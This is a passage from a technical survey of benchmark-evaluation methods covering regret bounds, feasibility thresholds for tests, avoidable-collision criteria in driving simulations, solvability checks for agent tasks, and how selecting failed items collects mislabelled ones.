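The corrections for these problems give very different estimates of how much error is unavoidable. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a representative classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. The estimated share of those errors that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the limit. Inoshita treats that as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

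The only claim that passed the paper's own checks is that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. Regret is therefore at most about two-thirds of the error, or about 26 percentage points for this classifier. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on regret should use this cautious figure, because attributing more of the error to ambiguity may hide a real weakness. The limit applies only to the same annotator pool, labels and input. A model that could read the writer's other messages would belong to a different comparison class and might exceed it.

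### Tests built from a known optimum

An evaluator can choose the optimum first and build the test around it, instead of having to search for the optimum afterwards. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does this for control tasks such as moving a jointed arm. The evaluator chooses a policy and its value in every state, then constructs an environment in which that policy is optimal. The agent trains in this environment without seeing the policy or its values, which the evaluator then uses to measure the agent's regret.

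The tasks use costs, so lower is better. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, c(s,a) the immediate cost of action a, and γ the discount on later costs. The check on the construction is:

residual(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ × the expected V of the next state − V(s)

Under the paper's technical conditions, the chosen policy is optimal if the residual is 0 for every action it takes and at least 0 for every other action. Suppose there is no discount (γ = 1) and the designer gives the current square a value of 5 and two neighbouring squares values of 3 and 1. If the optimal move is to the square with value 3, that move must cost 2. Moving to the square with value 1 must cost at least 4, since otherwise it would be the better move. The designer can fill in a whole environment this way without searching for the best policy.

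For physical systems, Ouerdane and colleagues fix the optimal values and the effect of the controls, then solve for how the system moves without control. The solution leaves part of that motion undetermined, so they can make it more complicated without changing the optimal cost. In one experiment, they trained five standard algorithms on tasks where the best action changes abruptly at a boundary. SAC, the best of the five, averaged costs about 105% above the optimum, and PPO averaged about 514% above it. An evaluator comparing only these five agents would have estimated SAC's average regret as zero.

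The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers deliberately kept training short, and their proof covers continuous motion, whereas the agents acted in steps of 0.05 seconds. One of the five configurations failed the optimality condition. The researchers say they excluded it from the certified results, but the caption of the results table still lists it.

Ouerdane and colleagues also separate the two reasons why an agent may fall short of an expert that sees everything:

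total gap = gap to the best policy with the agent's own view + cost of the missing information

In maze B, our agent scores 0.5 less than a program that knows the right corridor. It could recover 0.1 of that by acting differently, and the other 0.4 is lost because it doesn't know where the goal is. For some constructed tasks, the designers can calculate both parts exactly, even when the agent sees only part of the environment.

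The construction limits realism because it requires mathematically convenient cost functions and dynamics. Its version for random disturbances does not cover disturbances that depend on the state or on earlier disturbances. The construction also can't supply the optimum of an existing test such as maze D. Ouerdane and colleagues warn that doing well on these tasks is not evidence that a system is ready for deployment, and that developers could overfit to the generated families. High regret on a constructed test proves that the agent could have done better on that test, but it doesn't show that the same weakness matters in practice.

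An evaluator could also use constructed tests to check how accurate the regret estimates are. This would involve estimating regret on these tests with reference agents or value predictions, then comparing the estimates with the true regret before using the same methods on other tests. The check would be most informative if the constructed tests resembled the real ones.

### Scoring tasks with and without a known optimum

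Benchmarks that contain many kinds of tasks need a common scale, and the end points of that scale determine what a score reveals about regret. *Agentick* (2026) presents 37 kinds of grid-world task with a program called an "oracle" for each. The score is:

oracle-normalised score = (agent's return − random agent's return) ÷ (oracle's return − random agent's return)

An agent that acts at random scores 0 on average, and one that matches the oracle scores 1. The oracle is the strongest program available, but some oracles fall short of the optimum on tasks that involve chance. An agent that beats the oracle scores above 1. The best agent overall scored 0.447, an average of 0.553 below the oracles. Its shortfall from the true optimum could be larger.

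Averaging can hide regret on this scale. An agent that scores 1.2 on one task and 0.8 on another averages 1.0, as if it had matched the oracle on both, although it has proven regret on the second. The same can happen on CO-Bench, a set of 36 optimisation problems described in *SpecEvo* (2026), because solutions that beat the best known result score above 1. An evaluator looking for weaknesses should therefore look at each task separately. A shortfall is also not proven regret if the oracle is a program that can look up objects the agent can't see, because its score may be higher than any agent with that view could reach.

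Lin and colleagues instead set the top of their scale at an upper bound, the hardware limit. A kernel scores 1.0 if it reaches that limit and 0.5 if it matches a fixed baseline. Their own AI optimiser produced kernels with a median score of 0.732. Because the hardware limit may be unreachable, a kernel's distance from 1.0 is the most its score could improve, unlike the distance from Agentick's 1.0, which is improvement known to be possible.

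Chen and colleagues use different scales for tasks with and without a known optimum. Their benchmark covers *black-box optimisation*, where the agent tries out settings and sees only how good each one is. On most tasks, the best of a few shared starting attempts gets 0 and the final result of a standard optimisation program gets 0.6. If b is the starting value, r the program's result, u the true optimum and y the agent's best value so far, then for values above r:

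optimum known: quality = 0.6 + 0.4 × (y − r) ÷ (u − r)

optimum unknown: quality = 1 − 0.4 × exp(−1.5 × (y − r) ÷ (r − b))

The first formula applies to artificial mathematical functions, and the second to tuning machine-learning models, configuring databases and placing components on chips. The second formula approaches 1 but never reaches it, so it always leaves room for a better result.

Suppose the starting value is 0, the standard program reaches 10 and the agent reaches 15. If the optimum is known to be 20, the agent's quality is 0.80. If it is known to be 100, the quality is 0.62. If the optimum is unknown, the quality is 0.81 regardless of its true value. So a quality of 0.81 on a database task means that the agent beat the standard program by half of that program's own improvement, not that 0.19 is left to gain.

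The open-ended scale avoids a problem with pools of reference agents, where adding an agent can reverse the order of two others. Chen and colleagues fix the scale without using the results of any agent in the comparison, so adding one leaves the other scores unchanged. The scale works for ranking agents, but an evaluator choosing tests by regret still needs a lower and an upper bound for each task.

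### Regret intervals

Together, the two bounds give a range for the regret. If L is the best score that any agent in the comparison class has reached, including the agent under evaluation, then:

guaranteed regret = L − J(a,t)

possible regret = U − J(a,t)

When scores are estimated from samples, the evaluator should allow for error in both directions. A cautious estimate of guaranteed regret subtracts the upper confidence limit of the agent's score from the lower confidence limit of the reference's score. The estimate of possible regret uses the agent's lower limit instead.

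In maze D the regret lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and in maze C it is exactly 0.3. If the suite has room for only one maze, we would choose C if we rank by guaranteed regret (0.3 against 0.1) and D if we rank by possible regret (0.8 against 0.3).

A third rule applies Savage's idea to the evaluator's own choice and minimises the worst mistake. If the evaluator picks C and the regret in D turns out to be 0.8, the suite has missed 0.5. If the evaluator picks D and its regret turns out to be 0.1, the suite has missed 0.2. The rule therefore picks D:

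| Maze chosen | Guaranteed regret | Possible regret | Largest loss from this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Operations researchers have studied the same kind of choice for items with uncertain costs. *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) describes how to choose a fixed number of items when each cost lies in a known interval. In the worst case for any choice, every chosen item has its highest possible cost and every other item has its lowest. For tests, more regret is better, so in the worst case the chosen tests have their lowest possible regret and the rest have their highest. The calculations for mazes C and D extend that work to test selection and are not published results.

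The rule is practical for large collections of tests. Most problems of this type become too hard to solve efficiently once the costs are uncertain, but *Combinatorial Optimization Problems with Balanced Regret* (2021) notes that choosing a fixed number of items seems to be an exception. *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) gives a running time for choosing p of n items that is proportional to n times the smaller of n and n − p. Choosing 100 tests from 10,000 would take on the order of 100 million steps, which a computer can do quickly.

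However, the choice can change when the evaluator adds a similar test. Suppose there is another maze, D2, with the same bounds as D. Choosing D could now miss 0.7, because D's regret might be 0.1 and D2's 0.8. Choosing C could still miss at most 0.5, so the rule picks C. If the suite has room for two mazes, the rule picks D and D2 and leaves out C, even though it would pick C for a suite of one. This happens because the rule assumes that the regrets in D and D2 can differ. If D2 is a mirror image of D and the agent plays both equally well, their regrets must be equal, and the evaluator should treat them as one test. *Robust Approach to Restricted Items Selection Problem* (2019) covers a related case, in which certain pairs of items can't be selected together. An evaluator could use such restrictions to keep near-duplicates out of a suite.

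An evaluator can reduce the largest expected loss further by choosing at random. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) develops this approach for interval costs. With only one copy of D, picking D with probability 5/7 and C with probability 2/7 keeps the expected loss to at most 1/7, or about 0.14, compared with 0.2 for always picking D. Choosing at random makes sense for a suite that draws new tests for each evaluation, but in a fixed suite the evaluator still ends up with one maze or the other.

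### Which rule for which suite

Guaranteed regret suits a published comparison of agents, or a list of faults for developers to fix, because on each selected test some reference has already done better than the agent. But it excludes any test on which no reference does better, even if the test would be easy for an agent of a different design.

Possible regret suits a search for dangerous failures before deployment, where overlooking a weakness is worse than investigating a false alarm. However, it can rank a test highly just because the test's upper bound is loose. When the only known upper bound is 1.0, possible regret is 1 minus the agent's score, so ranking by it is the same as worst-score selection. Maze A would come first, with a possible regret of 1.0, until the evaluator noticed the wall around the goal and lowered the upper bound. The rule is therefore useful only if the evaluator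 has put some work into the upper bounds.

Minimising the worst mistake suits an evaluator who has to fill a fixed number of places and has no sound basis for assigning probabilities. It also depends on the upper bounds, but it uses the guaranteed regret as well. With two tests, it always selects the one whose interval has the higher midpoint, which here is D, at 0.45 compared with 0.3 for C.

With probabilities, the evaluator can compare expected regret instead. If every value between 0.1 and 0.8 is equally likely for D, its expected regret is 0.45 and D wins. Now suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the reference has already reached the optimum, and the regret is 0.1, or some agent could solve the maze every time, and the regret is 0.8. If p is the probability that the maze is fully solvable, then:

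expected regret in D = 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p

D's expected regret exceeds 0.3 when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. At 40%, D has the higher expected regret (0.38), although C is more likely to have the higher actual regret. That is acceptable in a suite of hundreds of tests, where differences between actual and expected regret average out, but someone choosing a single demonstration for a report might prefer C.

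The probabilities should come from experience with similar tests. An evaluator could take mazes that looked like D a year ago and count how many later turned out to be fully solvable. But the count could be misleading, because mazes whose optimum somebody has since worked out may be easier than the rest. If the evaluator can't say whether p is closer to 10% or to 60%, the calculation is unreliable, and the rules based only on the bounds are safer.

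### When to narrow the interval

More work on the bounds is worthwhile only if it could change which tests the evaluator selects. Maze D ranks above maze C only if D's optimum is more than 0.5, so a new reference that scores 0.6 on D would put D first, and a proof that no agent can score above 0.4 on D would put C first. Raising the best reference score on D from 0.3 to 0.4 would leave the order undecided. If the suite has room for both mazes, the evaluator doesn't need to rank them.

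More computation often improves the choice only slightly. If every regret between 0.1 and 0.8 is equally likely, picking D without further work gives an expected regret of 0.45. Learning the true value first, and then picking whichever maze had the higher regret, would give about 0.48 on average. The extra 0.03 may not justify days of computing. More work is easier to justify when the same suite will decide many later evaluations, or when hundreds of tests have intervals that cross the cut-off for inclusion.

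The best first step depends on the test. If maze D has fixed walls and a fixed goal, and moves always have the same effect, replaying one of the reference agent's successful attempts would raise the lower bound from 0.3 to 1.0 with almost no extra computation. If the moves or the goal involve chance, the evaluator needs repeated runs of a stronger reference or a tighter upper bound. For a maze that nobody has solved, the regret could be anything from 0 to 1, and searching every square reachable from the start may be enough to show that it is 0.

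## Excluding tests that no agent could pass

Evaluators often don't need to know the best achievable score on a test. It may be enough to know whether any agent could pass, which is usually easier to find out. A test is *feasible* if some agent in the comparison class can reach a stated passing score, λ:

test t is feasible if J*(t) ≥ λ

The bounds from the previous section can show whether a test is feasible without the exact optimum. If some agent in the class has already reached λ, the test is feasible. If a proven upper bound lies below λ, it is infeasible. Otherwise, the evaluator doesn't know yet. On a pass/fail test that involves no chance, a single success proves feasibility, but no number of failures can prove infeasibility.

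### A penalty for infeasible tests

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, build this definition into a training method called FARR. As in worst-score training, an adversary looks for the conditions in which the agent scores lowest. The developer doesn't have to say in advance which conditions are too hard. The adversary may choose any of them, but it pays heavily for infeasible ones:

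adversary's payoff on test t = −J(a,t) if J*(t) ≥ λ, and −C otherwise

C is larger than any score the agent could get, so the adversary does worse with any infeasible test than with any feasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that if neither side can gain by changing its strategy in this game, neither could gain by changing that strategy in a game where the adversary can choose only feasible tests.

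In their example, a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets and can't see which one holds it. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot loses points if it tries and fails. Without the penalty on the adversary, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet and the robot learns never to try. With λ = 1 and C = 500, the adversary moves the bowl to the middle cabinet, and the robot learns always to try.

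To estimate whether a condition is feasible, the researchers train a separate agent on that condition alone and see whether it reaches λ. Like any reference agent, it may fail because its training was too short. Because it trains on only one condition, it can also learn something the tested agent can't know. For example, an agent that has only ever found the bowl in the middle cabinet knows where to look. The comparison class therefore includes agents with an advantage the tested agent can't have.

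Their clearest experiment uses a 5-by-5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent searches for a hidden goal and loses a point for each step, up to 20 steps. Stepping into the lava costs 15 points and ends the attempt. The adversary may place the goal in the lava. The threshold is −10.

Under worst-score training, the adversary always put the goal in the lava. The agent learned to jump in immediately, because it would lose 20 points by searching without success and about 15 by jumping. Training on random goals had the same result, since most of the possible goals were in the lava. Regret-based training put most goals on the platform, but the agent's worst score on those goals was still lower than with FARR. The lava goals still had some regret because an agent that searches for 20 steps loses about 5 points more than one that jumps.

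Lanier and colleagues also trained three simulated robots to move while random forces pushed them forwards or backwards, using three thresholds for each robot. Worst-score training failed every time because the adversary chose pushes that made progress almost impossible. FARR did well at all the thresholds, whereas regret-based training and training on random pushes did well only at some.

The experiments measured each agent's worst score over the feasible conditions, which is what FARR is designed to raise. Regret-based training scored lower, but it has a different objective, so regret may still be a good guide to weaknesses. The results show that an evaluator who wants the lowest score among feasible tests should search for it directly.

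FARR removes infeasible tests and then selects the one with the worst score, so it corrects for sealed mazes but not for low maximum scores. With a threshold of 0.6, maze B stays in the candidate pool. FARR then selects B over C because our agent scores 0.5 in B and 0.7 in C, although it could gain only 0.1 in B and 0.3 in C.

### Choosing the passing score

The threshold determines which of the four mazes remain:

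| Passing score | Maze A | Maze B | Maze C | Maze D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | feasible | feasible | feasible | feasible |
| 0.3 | infeasible | feasible | feasible | feasible |
| 0.6 | infeasible | feasible | feasible | unknown |
| 0.8 | infeasible | infeasible | feasible | unknown |

A threshold of 0 excludes nothing, so the sealed maze comes first again. In the lava world, a threshold of −20 would have the same effect and turn FARR back into worst-score training.

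Setting the threshold too high removes tests on which the agent has a real weakness. Suppose the best delivery robot completes a difficult route 80% of the time and ours completes it 10% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the evaluator would discard the route as infeasible, even though our robot has a regret of 0.7 on it. The remaining tests would make our robot look better than it is. In the lava world, a threshold of 0 would keep only the tests with goals right next to the start, if any.

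Lanier and colleagues recommend deriving the threshold from the task's requirements. Ideally, the threshold is the lowest average return an optimal agent would get under any condition it will meet after deployment. They suggest that even if that figure is unknown, tuning one threshold may be easier than setting separate limits for every feature of a complex environment. They always trained and tested with the same threshold, so their results don't show how much a wrong choice hurts performance.

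Before deployment, a hidden weakness is worse than a false alarm, so the evaluator should set the threshold low and inspect the doubtful cases by hand.

### Avoidable collisions

Avoiding a crash is the natural passing condition for a driving test. But software that generates dangerous traffic can always have another vehicle swerve into the car at the last moment, causing a crash that is no evidence of how well the car drives. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore define a solvable traffic scenario the same way FARR defines a feasible condition, by requiring that at least one driving policy achieve a minimum safety score. They also point out that realistic traffic isn't always solvable, because another driver's plausible manoeuvre can still make a crash unavoidable.

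Nobody can try every driving policy, so researchers use practical criteria, which can give conflicting results. For example, this can happen when a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a crate falls from a lorry and lies still in the lane 35 metres ahead.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a rule about space. They look at the two seconds before the impact. The collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in that period, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

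stopping distance = v² ÷ (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

Here v is the speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the assumed maximum deceleration. At 20 metres per second, the result is 400 ÷ 13 + 1.5, or about 32.3 metres. The crate is 35 metres away, so the collision is avoidable.

This calculation assumes that the car brakes the instant the crate lands. The rule can also count road that was clear before there was any reason to brake. If another car cuts in 0.3 seconds before the impact, the lane may have been empty for 100 metres a second earlier, and the rule would count the collision as avoidable. The rule can also count an avoidable collision as unavoidable. A car following another at the same speed usually doesn't need its full stopping distance, because the vehicle ahead keeps moving as it brakes.

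Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers themselves and that the rule provides only weak evidence. By this rule, 40% of the collisions their software produced were avoidable in one set-up and 80% in another with a different speed policy for the car, an average of 60%. Their software found more avoidable collisions than the methods they compared it with, but the percentage is a poor estimate of how many of the crashes a real driver could have prevented.

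Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, try to estimate what an ideal driver could do from the current positions and speeds. They assign a value of −1 to any moment at which the car is far enough from the attacking vehicle, and 16 to any moment at which it is too close. Then:

V(s) = the lowest value, over all driving policies, of the worst moment from state s onwards

V is −1 if some policy keeps the car far enough away throughout, and 16 if none does. The states with V at or below 0 form the *largest feasible region*. Cui and colleagues can't calculate V exactly, so they train a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions.

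Their software considers the attacking vehicle's 20 most likely next moves and picks the one that brings it closest to the car, as long as the network predicts that the car could still escape. When Diffusion Planner, a standard driving program, controlled the car in scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it avoided a collision in 86.5% of cases, compared with 52.7% when the software ignored the feasible region. The attacks were still dangerous, since a car that followed its originally recorded path crashed in 76.1% of scenarios, compared with 82.7% without the restriction.

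Each scenario that Diffusion Planner survives is solvable, whatever the network predicted. The remaining 13.5% may be impossible, or a better planner might survive them. Diffusion Planner also supplied some of the network's training data, so the scenarios may suit it better than they suit other planners. The formula considers only the distance to the attacking vehicle, so it would count swerving into a third car as an escape.

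### Knowing the attack in advance

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, change one vehicle's movements in a traffic scene into an attack, such as cutting in or braking hard, and then search for a path that lets the tested car avoid the collision. The car must carry on as before until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. Braking by the vehicle ahead becomes observable at the start of the first 0.4-second stretch in which that vehicle slows at more than 2 metres per second squared. After the delay, the tested car may respond within set limits on acceleration and turning. It must stay on the road and touch no other vehicle, except one that hits it from behind.

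With the delay, the car can no longer stop before it reaches the crate. It covers 12 metres in 0.6 seconds, leaving 23 metres in which to stop. At a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared it needs about 31 metres, so it hits the crate at roughly 10 metres per second. The collision is avoidable only if the car can brake harder or steer around the crate.

The search has its own weakness, because it plans the escape using full information about what the attacker will do. Suppose a van ahead is straddling two lanes and will move fully into either the left or the right one. The car is too close to stop and has to choose a lane before the van moves. For each of the van's moves, the search finds a path through the other lane, so both scenarios count as avoidable. But a driver who can't predict the van has to choose the same lane in both scenarios, and crashes in one of them. If the van is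 equally likely to go either way, no driver can avoid more than half the collisions on average.

A planner with full knowledge of the attack has the same unfair advantage as the solver that knew the right corridor in maze B. If the planner searches exhaustively and finds no escape, no driver could have escaped. If it finds one, a driver without that knowledge may still have had no good option. A successful response that doesn't use that knowledge is much better evidence that a driver could have passed the test.

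Zeng and colleagues provide such evidence by replacing the computed path with a fixed response, in which the car waits until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable and then brakes in its lane. Their method had produced valid scenarios in 284 of 400 attempts. The fixed response avoided a collision in all 284, though 14 of these results relied on the exception for being hit from behind.

The largest deceleration required was 2.0 metres per second squared, less than a third of what Ghazal and colleagues assume a car can manage. The collisions are therefore clearly avoidable, but the scenarios demand only gentle braking. Zeng and colleagues note that a constant in the definition of the attack determines how hard the car has to brake, so a tester could change it to make the scenarios more demanding. The tester would then need to check the fixed response again, because it might fail where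 a good driver would avoid a collision by steering.

### The careful and competent driver

The best possible driver may be too strict a standard for an automated car. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, instead uses a careful and competent driver as its reference. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use this idea to test whether the automated car is responsible for a collision. After a collision, they rerun the scenario with the attacking vehicle on the same path and a model of the competent driver in place of the automated car. The collision counts against the automated car if the model avoids it.

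Their main model, which they describe as the one the regulation prescribes, follows the car's original path and controls only its speed. It calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The *proactive* number, P, reflects whether the car could stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard. The *critical* number, K, reflects how close a collision is at the current accelerations. The model then brakes as follows:

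if K is above 0: braking = K × (maximum − comfortable) + comfortable

if K is 0: braking = P × comfortable

If comfortable braking is 3 metres per second squared and the maximum is 7, a K of 0.5 gives braking of 0.5 × (7 − 3) + 3 = 5 metres per second squared. The model applies this braking gradually after a reaction delay.

Xiao and colleagues applied the test to collisions that their own software generated from recorded city traffic. The main model avoided 88.7% of them, a Japanese model of a competent driver avoided 79.7%, and a model based on formal safe distances avoided 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8%, and none avoided another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, responsibility depends on which model the evaluator chooses. Collisions from an older generator, STRIVE, were far less useful because the main model could avoid only 7.3%.

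Unlike criteria that researchers invent for their own software, the official standard exists independently of the system under test, and developers can't adjust it to make their results look better. But it is less suited to roundabouts, where the main model avoided only 57.5% of the collisions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the model being able to brake but not steer, and they consider its results strongest for conflicts along the direction of travel.

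The standard is also based on what a competent person would do, and a machine can sometimes do better. A competent driver who needs 0.6 seconds to react and can only brake will hit the crate. An automated car that reacts in 0.1 seconds covers 2 metres before braking and stops within the remaining 33. If that car crashes anyway, the crash doesn't count as its fault under the competent-driver standard, although the car has regret compared with other fast-reacting cars. A regulator may reasonably accept this, but a developer looking for improvements should keep the crate test.

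| Criterion | What has to avoid the collision | Delay before responding | What a favourable result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazal and colleagues | a formula for side room and stopping distance | none | whether there was any reason to respond yet |
| Cui and colleagues | an ideal driver, as estimated by a network | none | whether the network is right |
| Zeng and colleagues | a path computed with the attack known | 0.6 seconds | whether a driver without that knowledge could do the same |
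| Xiao and colleagues | a model of a competent driver | a set reaction delay | whether the attacker would have kept to its path |

The criteria also work well together. An evaluator can run the formula, which takes little compute, on every collision, then replay the doubtful ones with a fixed braking response. Any collision this braking avoids can go into the suite. A full search is worthwhile only for the rest, and any path it finds is a reason to investigate further.

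### Human and hinted checks for language agents

Evaluators can rarely use a calculation, such as stopping distance, to show that a language agent could pass a test, so they look for someone who can solve it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests whether agents can answer questions by searching a small artificial internet of 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. In the adversarial condition, a false but convincing article appears at the top of the first search results. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it.

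Shah and Ozgur designed the questions to remain solvable. Several independent articles support each true claim, while the planted claim usually appears in only one. Agents can make up to 100 rounds of searches and page requests, so they can still find the accurate articles despite the planted one. The researchers also had people attempt the task, and they cite this as confirmation that agents fail because they don't search, compare and combine the evidence well enough.

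GPT-5's own results provide a second check. An agent that always ignored the first result of its first search would see almost the same articles under attack as GPT-5 sees in the normal condition, so it should be able to answer about 65% of the questions correctly. The average regret under attack is therefore roughly 47 percentage points, even if no agent can do better than GPT-5 does in the normal condition. Ignoring the first result would be a bad policy in other settings, but GPT-5 has all the information it needs to follow it.

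Both checks concern the average, so a few questions may be impossible even if people answer nearly all of them correctly. An adversarial search for the lowest scores is likely to pick those questions. Before including a question in a suite, the evaluator should confirm that someone has answered it correctly under the same conditions, with the false article present and the same search tool.

Having people check automatically generated tests quickly becomes expensive. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead use an agent that is given hints. Their system generates customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change a database, for example to rebook a flight. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. The generator starts from a sequence of tool calls and writes a task around it, so a solution exists from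 the start.

A program first checks that the intended tool calls run without errors. This shows that the right final state is reachable, but the customer might never mention a detail the agent needs. The system therefore gives a second agent the list of tool calls in random order, with some details blanked out, and lets it attempt the task with the simulated customer. This agent has to work out the plan and obtain the missing details. The system generates the task again if the agent fails, and tries a different sequence of tool calls after repeated failures.

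The hint helps because it gives the agent information that the tested agent lacks, as with the driver who knows the attack in advance. A hinted success is therefore weaker evidence that the task can be solved without the hint. Suppose the right solution includes sending the customer a voucher, but nothing in the conversation or the company's rules calls for one. The hinted agent sees a voucher command in its list and sends one, so the task passes the check. An agent without the list has no reason to send a voucher and could solve the task only by luck. One unhinted success, even by a much stronger agent, would be better evidence that the task is solvable.

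The system does the hinted run first, to check that the tasks are solvable. It then makes them harder by having the customer speak less clearly and adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. On the finished tasks, Gemini-3-Flash succeeded between 28% and 61% of the time, compared with 82% to 94% on the original benchmark. Evaluators who use this method should repeat the solvability check on the finished tasks, because a change meant to make a task harder can also remove the only clue to its solution.

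A checking agent's failure to solve a task is a poor reason to discard it. If the agent solves a hard task 30% of the time, it will fail three runs in a row with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. A filter that discards tasks after three failed runs would then remove about a third of such tasks, and even more of the harder ones. The suite would be left with tasks that the current checking agent can solve. Evaluators can avoid this by moving unsolved tasks to a separate list and retrying them with stronger agents.

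### Open mathematical problems

Some tests have no known solution. For example, an evaluator might ask an agent to prove or disprove mathematical conjectures that nobody has settled. If a reliable check confirms the agent's answer, the problem was solvable and the agent was able to solve it. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the problem may have been one that no agent could solve.

A problem that nobody has solved may or may not be solvable, and the history of mathematics has examples of both. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem in about 1637, and every attempt to prove the general case failed until Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. More than 350 years of failure did not mean that a proof was impossible. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is an example of the other kind. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set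 theory can neither prove nor refute it, provided those axioms are consistent, so nobody could pass a test that asked for a proof or a refutation from those axioms.

A simple calculation shows how little one failure says. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that some agent in the comparison class could solve a problem. If the problem is solvable, the tested agent has a 30% chance of solving it. The probability of failure is then:

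0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

After a failure, the probability that the problem was solvable is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15%. The evaluator learns very little, because failure was likely either way. If the problem had a known proof that the comparison class could find, the same failure would show that the agent had missed something achievable.

In a suite of 100 such problems, the agent would solve about 6 on average. Only about 20 of the problems may have been solvable, and nobody can say which, so a score of 6% may understate the agent's ability. The evaluator should therefore report the number of problems solved separately from the scores on tests with known solutions. Combining them would lower an agent's score simply because the suite contained more open problems.

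Whether a test is solvable also depends on the time limit. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, so even a problem that has a proof may be out of reach for an agent given one afternoon.

Once an agent solves a problem that others failed under the same limits, the evaluator knows that the problem was feasible and can count the earlier failures as regret. To do this, the evaluator has to record every agent's attempts, including the time and tools allowed.

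## Faulty test items and selection by model failure

A test can be feasible but faulty. An agent can pass the maze with the broken checker, but only by wandering onto the wrong square. Evaluators who build a suite from tests that models fail tend to collect faulty items, because a correct answer to a faulty item often counts as a failure.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and sort the apparent mistakes by cause. In a *model error*, the only kind that reveals a weakness in the model, the problem and its reference answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a *grader error*, the model is right but the automatic grader marks it wrong, usually because the model wrote the answer in an equivalent form or used a different convention. In a *benchmark error*, the problem or its reference answer is defective, for example because the problem leaves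 out an assumption that the answer depends on.

### The share of failures that are faulty

Bayes' rule shows how many of a model's failures to expect from faulty items. Let π be the share of all items that are faulty, c the share of faulty items that the model fails, and q the share of sound items that it fails. Then:

faulty share of failures = πc ÷ (πc + (1 − π)q)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) are faulty and a model fails all 50. If it also fails 190 of the 950 sound questions (20%), faulty questions account for 50 of its 240 failures, or about 21%. A better model might also fail all 50 faulty questions but only about 48 of the sound ones (5%). Faulty questions then account for 50 of its 98 failures, or about 51%. The share is larger because the better model fails fewer sound questions.

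Requiring several models to fail makes the problem worse. If three models each fail 20% of the sound questions independently, all three fail only about 8 of them. The faulty share is then 50 ÷ 58, or roughly 87%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the share rises more slowly. If all three failed exactly the same sound questions, it would stay at 21%.

The calculation assumes that every item is clearly sound or clearly faulty, that the evaluator knows how common faulty items are, and that models always fail them. The last assumption is often too strong. A model may match a wrong answer key by guessing, by making the same mistake as the item's author, or by having memorised the key. If the better model fails only 60% of the faulty items, they make up 39% of its failures instead of 51%.

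### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels people had rechecked in two separate projects. Guo applied different selection rules to the images and used the corrected labels to count how many of the selected images had been mislabeled. The rules varied in how many classifiers had to misclassify an image and how many different crops of it each classifier had to get wrong.

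When only one standard classifier had to fail, about a quarter of the images remained, and 28% of these had wrong labels. When all 66 had to fail, 3.8% remained, and 61% of these had wrong labels. Each time the share of remaining images halves, the share of them with wrong labels rises about 1.4-fold (1.34-fold when Guo added classifiers and 1.49-fold when Guo added views). By this rule, if 28% of the selected images have wrong labels, a stricter selection that keeps half as many would raise that to about 39%.

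Guo's formula is a shorter form of Bayes' rule, in which f is the share of all images that survive:

share of survivors with wrong labels = πc ÷ f

With 11.1% wrong labels overall, the figures for all 66 classifiers give a c of about 0.21, meaning that no classifier matched the label on about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images. The same was true of fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels are therefore more common among these images than in the full set, even though classifiers often match wrong labels.

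The data also support the prediction that better models have a larger share of faulty items among their failures. The share of a classifier's mistakes that were on wrongly labelled images ranged from 18% for AlexNet, an early and comparatively weak model, to 42% for the most accurate of the 66. CIFAR-10 is a simpler collection with only 0.8% of its labels wrong, and the best classifiers rarely miss its correctly labelled images. One of the strictest selections from it left 13 images, 7 of which had wrong labels.

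Even when an image is correctly labelled, misclassifying it isn't always evidence of a classifier's weakness. Another 26% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier might have named a different one. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object and had no classifier name anything in the picture.

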